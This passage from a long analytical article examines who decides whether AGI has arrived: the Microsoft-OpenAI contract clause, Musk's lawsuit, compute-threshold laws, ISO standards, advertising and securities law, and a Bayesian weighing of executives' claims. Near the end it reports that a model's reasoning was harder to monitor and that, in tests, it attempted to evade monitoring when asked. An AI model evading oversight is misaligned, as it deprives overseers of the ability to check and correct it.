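The signed contract may have addressed some or all of these points, but only the companies could know. If the panel had said "yes", the public would not have known what standard it had applied.

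In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure investors and customers that their relationship was unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). It said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were also unchanged, but it did not give the definition. There is no known public record of the panel's appointment. The companies' statements of February and April 2026 don't mention one, and neither does Willison's history of the clause.

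### How the companies removed the need for an answer

The October deal had already reduced what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI achieved AGI. Under the earlier terms, AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's new technology. The deal let Microsoft keep its licence to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified claim of AGI would still have ended its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but not to other valuable material such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running them.

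OpenAI still had reasons to declare AGI, because a "yes" would have ended both its revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. Field (2025) wrote in *OpenAI has an AGI problem* that the company came out of the deal under "an entirely new level of pressure" to achieve AGI. Microsoft would have lost the revenue share, but a declaration would also have lifted the contract's limit on the computing power it could use if it built its own AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property.

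Six months later the companies changed the terms again. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. The table compares the two sets of published terms.

| Term | Effect of a "yes" under the October 2025 deal | April 2026 deal |
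|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Continues through 2032 | Continues through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | End | Ended; OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | End | Continue through 2030, up to the cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | End (in 2030 at the latest) | Not mentioned |
| Computing limits on Microsoft's own AGI work | End when OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

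The April announcement never uses the term AGI. Willison inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the clause had ended, and Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the companies had dropped both the clause and the panel. Both are very likely right, since the payments no longer depend on AGI and the exclusivity has ended. But the companies published only a summary, so it is unclear what happened to the research rights.

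The companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership and make it more predictable. Microsoft secured payments that no declaration of AGI could stop, and no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI got a cap on what it owed and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have found it hard to value a company whose largest partnership could change suddenly because of an unnamed panel's decision.

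As Field pointed out, OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current description of its governance, sets out the powers of the nonprofit and its board but does not say who decides when AGI has arrived. When Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" in September 2026, no payment or licence in the published terms depended on whether he was right.

### Musk's request for a ruling

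Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In his 2024 complaint, he claimed that OpenAI's founders had promised him a nonprofit that would develop AGI for humanity and share its technology openly. He argued that licensing GPT-4 to Microsoft broke that promise, and that GPT-4, if it was AGI, also fell outside the licence. He asked the court for a "judicial determination" that GPT-4 was AGI, and for another covering a rumoured project called Q* and other models in development.

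Musk went to a judge because he didn't trust the board. He argued in his complaint that after November 2023 the directors lacked expertise in AI and owed their seats to Altman and Microsoft, so they would have every reason to delay a finding that would end Microsoft's licence, and AGI would "always be a day away". This was a plausible account of the board's incentives, though Musk also stood to benefit from a ruling that disrupted a competitor.

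Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was thin. It consisted mainly of exam results and a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers called the model an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI, and the word "incomplete" counts against him. GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, but that doesn't show that it can run a law practice. The complaint also claims that GPT-4 was better than people at "a wide variety" of economically valuable tasks, but the contract required AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work and to be highly autonomous.

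A week later, OpenAI's *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024) denied that any founding agreement existed. It answered the AGI claim only in a parenthesis, saying that the technology did not have human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI had as much at stake as Musk, because a ruling that GPT-4, its most advanced model, was AGI would have taken the model away from the company funding OpenAI.

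No judge ruled on the AGI question. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August, which OpenAI moved to dismiss in October (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim*). In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a campaign to harm the company that included harassing lawsuits and "a sham bid" for its assets (OpenAI, 2025). By the time of the trial in spring 2026, the dispute was about the nonprofit. The court had to decide whether Musk's dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, whether the two men had violated it, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves, none of which required a finding about AGI.

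On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue, and they did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims (AP, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Since the jury's finding concerned dates, an appeal would be unlikely to produce a ruling on whether any model is AGI.

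### Whether a judge could have decided

In 2024, OpenAI's lawyers gave a practical reason to doubt that a lawsuit could settle the question. They described the facts as highly technical and expected disputes over expert witnesses. Their client wanted the case dismissed, but people with no stake in it have pointed to a similar difficulty. Willison, a software developer, quotes the Charter's definition and says that a contract that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete". A judge would have had to fill in the gaps that Aguilera Briones found in the Charter's wording, while each side's experts proposed readings that suited their client.

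A court could still have ruled despite these objections. Courts regularly interpret vague contract terms, and a judge could have interpreted this one without a theory of intelligence. The legal question would have been what Microsoft and OpenAI meant in 2019. Drafts and emails could have helped to answer it, but the answer would have settled only the scope of one licence.

Musk's first case had procedural problems too. He wanted a ruling on what Microsoft's licence covered but didn't name Microsoft as a defendant. The licence also left OpenAI's board to decide whether the company had reached AGI, so a court might have considered only whether the board had acted honestly.

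The verdict also came more than three years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Even if the court had ruled on the model then, its decision would have concerned a system that OpenAI had long since replaced.

Microsoft and OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake, good lawyers and access to the models, so they were better placed than almost anyone to set up a working way to judge AGI. They tried a board, reportedly a profit test, and then a panel, and finally chose a contract that worked the same way whether or not AGI had been reached. Their choice shows that a private agreement is a poor place to look for a public verdict, because the parties can drop the question once it stops being useful to them. It doesn't show that nobody can judge an AGI claim, since the companies had commercial reasons to want fixed dates and capped payments.

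## Why no law, regulator or standards body decides

A law could bind every developer, including those that never signed a contract about AGI. But the main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States base their duties chiefly on how much computation went into training a model, not on whether the model counts as AGI. Announcing AGI therefore doesn't change a developer's obligations under those laws.

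### Computing thresholds

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category that sounds like AGI but includes much weaker systems than most people would call AGI. These models display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the Act's wording as reproduced in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. That is typical for a model with a billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a phone. The threshold is only a guide, so a model above it that can do nothing but transcribe speech would not be general-purpose, according to an example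 from the Commission's guidelines reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that such a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission then accepts or rejects that argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

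This procedure has much of what AGI claims lack: a published threshold, an official who decides, a way to contest the presumption, and a court that makes the final ruling on what the act means. But the Commission compares a model with the best existing models, and nobody has to compare it with a person. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with that much compute would fall under the stricter duties, although DeepMind's researchers rated GPT-4's generation of models as no more than "emerging AGI".

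California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the act to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

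| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Broad range of tasks; about 10^23 FLOP as a guide | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force, with fines since August |
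| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Not yet in force |

Legislators have practical reasons to count operations. A developer can work out the total before training ends from the number of chips and the hours they will run. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about a month. A regulator can check that total without a theory of intelligence. A company facing fines also needs to know in advance whether a law covers it, which it couldn't know if the law applied "on reaching AGI". The developer would have a strong incentive to deny that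 it had reached AGI, and the regulator would have to win the argument over what the term means before it could enforce the law.

These triggers measure the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Both laws provide for revisions, but neither revision process requires anyone to decide what AGI is. The Commission must adjust its threshold when technology requires it, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions annually from 2027.

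### Official texts that mention AGI

The U.S. Congress put the term "artificial general intelligence" into a statute in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law, orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", forecast the technologies that could lead to it, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public.

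The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. An earlier Senate bill would have called the committee the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, according to Congress Docket. The final law dropped the term from the name but kept it in the list of tasks. The committee may well need a working definition to write its report, and other agencies could borrow it. But the law gives the committee no power to rule on a company's claim, and its policies cover only the Defense Department's own use of AI. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

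Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI point out that the same defence law requires a standard way of assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon would be acting as a second party, and its findings could show whether a model suits military work, a narrower question than whether the model is AGI.

The White House has adopted the term "Super Intelligence" without setting a test for it. Executive Order 14434, from September 2026, tells federal agencies to use the term instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on the president's order. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the new term covers the existing legal definition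 of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. An email spam filter meets that definition. The president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, but Congress would have to enact it. A company can't cite the order as official recognition that its model is superintelligent, because the order makes no finding about any model.

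Some bills in Congress try to define superintelligence by ability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence, which their bill defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve advanced systems before deployment, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defines a superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds people across most domains, works autonomously for long periods and could potentially modify itself. The first two conditions are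 close to OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI.

Under either bill, officials or judges would eventually have to decide whether a system had reached human level, which would be the nearest thing to a public ruling on AGI. The Sanders-Casar wording, as Cappelletti reports it, still doesn't specify which humans or which abilities count, and a defendant facing prison would dispute both. Congress has passed neither bill, and Cappelletti considers the Sanders-Casar proposal unlikely to pass.

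### What ISO standards define and certify

The international standards bodies have defined AGI. ISO/IEC 22989, their 2022 vocabulary for artificial intelligence, describes it as a type of AI system that handles a broad range of tasks with "a satisfactory level of performance". A note adds that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. GPT-6 Astra plausibly meets the first description and clearly fails the second, since it has no body. Neither description comes with a list of tasks or a pass mark that a laboratory could use to test a product, because the document is meant to help engineers and regulators use words consistently.

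Companies can get a certificate for a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which covers management systems for AI. To get one, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certification body checks whether it does so. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate.

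The certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work. A hospital that only uses a chatbot can earn the same certificate as the company that built it, and a developer could pass or fail because of its record-keeping, regardless of how capable its model is. The older ISO 9001 certificate for quality management likewise shows that a car factory has a consistent process, but doesn't establish how well its cars perform. A buyer who saw "ISO-certified" beside an AGI claim could easily take the certificate as support for the claim, although no auditor had examined what the model can do.

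### Government testers and their mandates

Two government institutes examine what AI models can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Commerce Department, arranges voluntary tests with developers. Its 2025 mandate covers abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and comparisons between American and foreign systems. The UK AI Security Institute studies similar dangers, along with the risk that people lose control of AI systems. When the British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, it specified that the institute was not a regulator and would not designate any system as "safe". Since the institute does not certify safety, which it was founded to study, it is unlikely to certify that a system is AGI.

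Their mandates also lead them to test the wrong range of abilities for judging AGI claims. A model that could design a pathogen would alarm both institutes even if it couldn't book a train ticket, but they might take no interest in one that matched an average office worker at everything. An executive order of June 2026 added classified benchmarking (The White House, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Secrecy makes sense for tests of hacking ability, since a published test would help attackers and let developers train models to pass it, but the public can't rely on results it isn't allowed to see.

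In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have until 31 December to hire external auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These auditors might gain the inside access that outside testers usually lack, but their job is to monitor model safety, and the companies will choose them.

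Three more bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use, but would delay most of its measures by 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent verification organisations. Under all three, the question is whether a model is too dangerous to release. An official could answer that without using the word AGI, and a company could pass the review and still have no support for an AGI claim.

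### Proposals for international certification

The most explicit plans to certify AGI have gone to the United Nations. *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper by Glenn on the UN's website, proposes that experts should agree on "initial conditions" for AGI and define them precisely enough for a third party to audit. His examples include an off-switch that the system can't disable, a log of its decisions like an aircraft's flight recorder, and human supervision whenever it copies itself. A system would need to pass the audit before it was licensed for public use, and the audit would have to run continuously because an AGI could keep rewriting its own code. In one of Glenn's scenarios, a treaty lets Interpol freeze an AGI that has failed its audit or has no licence.

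Glenn leads the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers. In 2025 he chaired an expert panel for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The panel recommended a global observatory for AGI, a certification system for secure and trustworthy AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency.

Certifying that an AGI is safe in this way would presuppose that somebody already knows which systems are AGI. If a licence depended on the certificate, a developer could avoid the audit by saying its system was a very good assistant rather than an AGI, and the inspectors would need a test for AGI to prove otherwise.

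Political agreement would also be difficult. Glenn estimated that a treaty and a governance system could take ten, twenty or more years to create and ratify. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, but its job is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy. The United States opposes anything stronger. In September 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued at the Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*.

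### Advertising law and "AGI has arrived"

Authorities can punish some false claims about AI without defining AGI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser without that evidence breaks the rule even if its claim later proves true. In arguments over AGI, by contrast, critics usually have to show that the company is wrong.

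The closest precedent is the FTC's 2024 case against DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such comparisons without evidence. A year later the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing. In both cases the agency could identify a definite claim and compare it with the company's evidence.

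"AGI has arrived" is a vaguer claim, so the FTC would first have to show that ordinary customers understand it as a factual claim about a product. A company would reply that it is puffery, the legal term for boasts so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on them. Context can defeat that defence. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the slogan alone was puffery, but that it became a misleading factual claim when used with advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

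On that reasoning, the sentence alone, said in an interview or at a press briefing, would probably survive a legal challenge. Huang was also talking about a customer's model, so his remark fits poorly in a case about Nvidia's own products. The same sentence would be at much greater risk on a sales page, above a chart comparing Astra with human accountants. An advertisement that read "Astra is AGI, so it can do your accountant's job" would need evidence about accountancy, which a high score in mathematics wouldn't provide.

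SB 53 has its own, narrower rule on false statements. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, or about how a developer manages that risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule doesn't cover "AGI has arrived" because that claim doesn't mention risk, though it might cover "We have built AGI and it cannot cause a catastrophe."

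### Securities law

US securities law separately protects investors by prohibiting false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. Regulators have used it against "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI does. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying its drive-through system eliminated human order-taking, when most orders still needed human help. That April, it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming to have automation that barely existed. Prosecutors alleged that contract workers were completing the purchases by hand.

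These cases depended on facts that investigators could count. Investors suing over the statement "AGI has arrived" would have to prove it false, and the company could defend it by choosing one of the looser definitions of AGI or by calling it an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents companies file when they sell shares to the public, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Brockman presented his view of Astra as a personal belief, which would help him in such a case.

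A lawsuit would be plausible if a company told investors that AGI had arrived while its own unpublished tests showed the model failing at ordinary office work. Such a claim would face closer scrutiny in a share prospectus than at a press briefing, which matters more as OpenAI reportedly prepares to list its shares. But the court would decide what the company knew and what investors would have understood, and could do so without deciding whether the model was AGI.

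These rules give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise a developer against making a precise AGI claim. Publishing a definition, a test and a pass mark would make the claim easier to verify, but also easier for the FTC and disappointed shareholders to prove false.

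## What company statements are worth as evidence

Brockman's and Huang's AGI claims are of the kind hardest to prove false, because neither man gave a definition, a test or a pass mark. Judging the claims requires asking what each man knew, what he stood to gain and what he actually said. The exact words matter because later accounts made Brockman sound surer than he was.

### What Brockman said about Astra

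Brockman discussed AGI at least twice around Astra's launch on 3 September. In an interview given before the announcement and published as Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "blurry" and said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that it never came. He thought "we're into the AGI era now" but didn't know which model had begun it. It might be the previous one, Astra or the next, and somewhere among them OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is partly a prediction about public opinion, and it allows that Astra may not meet that threshold.

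Brockman went further at the press briefing, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. His other remarks were more cautious. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that he found it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and said it would also be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. He guessed that in a couple of years people would look back and date AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves", as Constantin quotes him, and then welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

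Someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the answer from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman replied, without saying yes, that the term no longer had a contractual trigger because the clause with Microsoft had ended, and he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

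OpenAI's written announcements were more reserved than its president was. The launch post used the letters "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. In *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, on its user forum, the company wrote that the phased release was helping to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That phrase comes from OpenAI's mission statement and would suit the release of any model, so it is weak evidence that Astra is AGI.

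OpenAI made no publicly known formal declaration that AGI had arrived, but its president said at a company press event that he personally thought it had. This was more than a private remark, since OpenAI held the event to promote a model and benefited from the coverage. But nobody can hold the company to it as they could to a signed statement from its board.

### How a personal opinion became a company claim

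Fried reported that Brockman was giving a personal belief, but the Axios headline attributed "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI. Constantin's headline attributed to Brockman the claim that AGI "has arrived", which is firmer than any of his quoted remarks. TechRepublic wrote that he "didn't mince words", but the sentence it quoted contained the hedge "not unreasonable". Five weeks after the launch, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributed Brockman's personal opinion to "OpenAI representatives".

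These changes removed words, such as "personally", that showed how far the claim went and whose it was. Each change is small, and none is an invention. A company's president does represent the company, and headlines have to be short.

Other details also changed in secondhand reports. The AGI Society credited "we're there" to the Stratechery interview, but the line isn't in the transcript. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that Brockman had used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which it gave as systems "generally smarter than humans" and attributed to the company's Charter. The Charter's wording is different, and Brockman's quoted remarks contain no definition.

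### Huang's post and Marcus's reply

Huang made his claim on X on Sunday 6 September, in reply to Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang congratulated OpenAI, mentioned the Nvidia chips that had trained Astra and promised "400K GPUs coming online next". By Monday morning the post had more than 10 million views. Huang used none of Brockman's hedges, although he was describing another company's model.

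Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, responded within hours. According to Forrester, he said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Others welcomed the post, including a cryptocurrency executive who called Huang the "most credible referee".

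Marcus was right about the missing definition, as anyone can check by reading the post. But he also called Astra "pretty impressive" and noted reports that it was "a genuine advance", in a comment that gleem quotes at length in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion. He had a stake in the matter too, since he had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and he found it vindicating that Astra did so.

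### Earlier claims by people who sell AI

The September claims followed several others from people whose companies sell AI or the chips it runs on. When Agüera y Arcas of Google and Norvig announced AGI in 2023, they meant systems that were general but not yet very skilled. Later speakers meant other things:

- In March 2026 Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman "We've achieved AGI", a remark that Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, set against the lack of an agreed definition. According to Roytburg, Huang meant an AI that could create a company worth $1 billion, and according to TechSpot (2026) he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He also conceded that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "0%", as R&D World reported.
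- During Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Brockman put progress at 80%, according to a news update titled *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026). He said that the models were smart but "not fully connected to the world".
- Shortly before Brockman's briefing, Altman said on a podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", as Information Age reported. He had earlier suggested that it might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central.

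Huang's March definition was at least specific. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically build a billion-dollar business, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until one exists. In September Huang didn't mention the billion-dollar company, so it was unclear whether he thought Astra had met his old standard or he had adopted a new one.

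Brockman's change of mind is easier to follow. During the lawsuit, he thought the models lacked a connection to the world. In the Stratechery interview, he called Astra's ability to operate a computer "almost this universal connector" because it lets the model use software that has no special interface for AI. In his view, Astra had gained much of what earlier models lacked. This is a reason to think he meant what he said in September, but it doesn't show that operating a computer was the last missing requirement for AGI.

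### Four kinds of statement

Company statements about AI can be opinions, forecasts, reports of measurements or admissions against interest. Each kind would take different evidence to disprove.

Brockman's statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there," is an opinion. Strictly, it is false only if he doesn't believe it, which a private message from the same week might reveal. Whether his belief is correct depends on a definition of AGI, which he didn't give. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Even a long list of such failures would not refute Brockman, because he never said that Astra could do everything a child can.

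Forecasts can fail if they have a date and a measurable outcome. In April 2026 Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were going to reach AGI, and that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". The forecast of better models would have failed if none had appeared by 31 December. It held up because Astra arrived in September, although "much better" is somewhat debatable. The AGI forecast can't fail because it had no deadline and no definition of AGI. Huang's 400,000 chips can be counted, but he didn't say when or where they would start running.

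If a company reports a measurement incorrectly, outsiders can show that it is wrong. When OpenAI wrote that Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, other laboratories could try to reproduce the score under the same conditions. Huang first posted that Astra had trained on 300,000 chips, then deleted the post and wrote 100,000, which agrees with OpenAI's own account. The Next Web pointed out that the corrected post could still mean 100,000 racks of 72 chips each, or 7.2 million chips, though it almost certainly didn't. Readers could argue about the figure because chips can be counted, but they had no way to check the claim in the same post that "AGI has arrived".

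An admission against interest is a statement that hurts the person or company making it. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a serious weakness in a product that companies are supposed to trust with unsupervised work. Researchers could disprove the admission by repeating the tests and finding Astra no harder to monitor. OpenAI also published a table in which a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.1, beat Astra on some benchmarks.

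Some statements that sound like admissions do the speaker little harm. In January 2025, after rumours that OpenAI had achieved AGI, Altman wrote "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it", and told fans to cut their expectations by "100x", according to Fortune (2025). An internal finding that one of OpenAI's systems already met the Charter's definition would have disproved this. The denial disappointed some fans, but it also suited OpenAI, because a claim of AGI would have threatened Microsoft's licence and people with low expectations are easier to impress. Admitting that a model is hard to control can similarly advertise its power. OpenAI also had a reason to publish its monitoring results before outsiders discovered the problem themselves.

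Admissions can also change in retelling. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported OpenAI as saying that Astra "still sometimes attempts to evade human oversight". The launch post's passage on monitoring is narrower and describes tests in which the model was explicitly asked to evade monitoring.

### How far a claim should change a listener's mind

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows why an admission usually deserves more weight than a boast. If T means that a claim is true and S means that the company makes the statement, the rule is:

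P(T given S) = P(S given T) × P(T) ÷ [P(S given T) × P(T) + P(S given not T) × P(not T)]

The strength of a company's statement as evidence depends on how much more often the company would make it if it were true than if it were false. The numbers below are invented to show the method, and nobody has measured the real rates.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has built AGI. The company would announce AGI 90% of the time if it had built it and 60% of the time if it hadn't, because the announcement attracts customers and investors either way. Of 1,000 such companies, 200 have AGI, and 180 of them announce it. The other 800 don't have it, but 480 of them announce it anyway. Only 180 of the 660 announcements are true, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

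The starting belief might also be 20% for an embarrassing claim, such as that a new model is harder to monitor than the old one. A company might admit this only 50% of the time if it were true, but it would hardly ever invent such a fault, perhaps 2% of the time when the claim is false. In 1,000 cases there would be 100 true admissions and 16 false ones, so an admission should raise belief to about 86%.

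| Invented numbers | AGI claim | Embarrassing admission |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the statement | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of the statement if true | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of the statement if false | 60% | 2% |
| Belief after the statement | about 27% | about 86% |

Companies in this example stay silent about half of their real faults, but an admission is still much stronger evidence than an AGI claim. A company is 25 times as likely to admit a fault when it has one as when it doesn't, but only 1.5 times as likely to claim AGI when the claim is true as when it is false.

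The same arithmetic applies when a second executive agrees. If Huang had reached his view independently and his claim had the same odds as Brockman's, the two claims together would raise the listener's belief to 36%. But Huang was celebrating a customer's launch and would probably have congratulated OpenAI whether or not Astra was AGI, so the listener's belief should stay much closer to 27%.

Silence can also be evidence. In the invented example, a company that has AGI stays silent 10% of the time and one that doesn't have it stays silent 40% of the time, so silence should lower belief that the company has AGI from 20% to about 6%. These figures don't apply directly to OpenAI's launch post, because OpenAI had a legal reason to leave the term out even if its staff believed that Astra was AGI. A written claim on a sales page carries more legal risk than a remark at a briefing, which courts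 would probably treat as puffery.

All these results depend heavily on the assumed 60% chance that a company would make a false AGI claim. A listener who puts that chance at 10% should end up at 69% rather than 27%. Much of the disagreement over how seriously to take Brockman and Huang is about this number. Huang's record suggests that his should be high, since by Fortune's count he had already declared AGI twice before Astra was a public product.

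### What the speakers stood to gain

OpenAI needs a lot of money. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed for a possible stock market listing, as the Associated Press' *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026) reported. Investors valued it at $852 billion at the time, although it was losing money. The market analyst Nate Elliott said OpenAI appeared to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic and had few other ways to raise the capital it needed. Anthropic and SpaceX were also preparing to sell shares, so the three companies would compete for some of the same investors.

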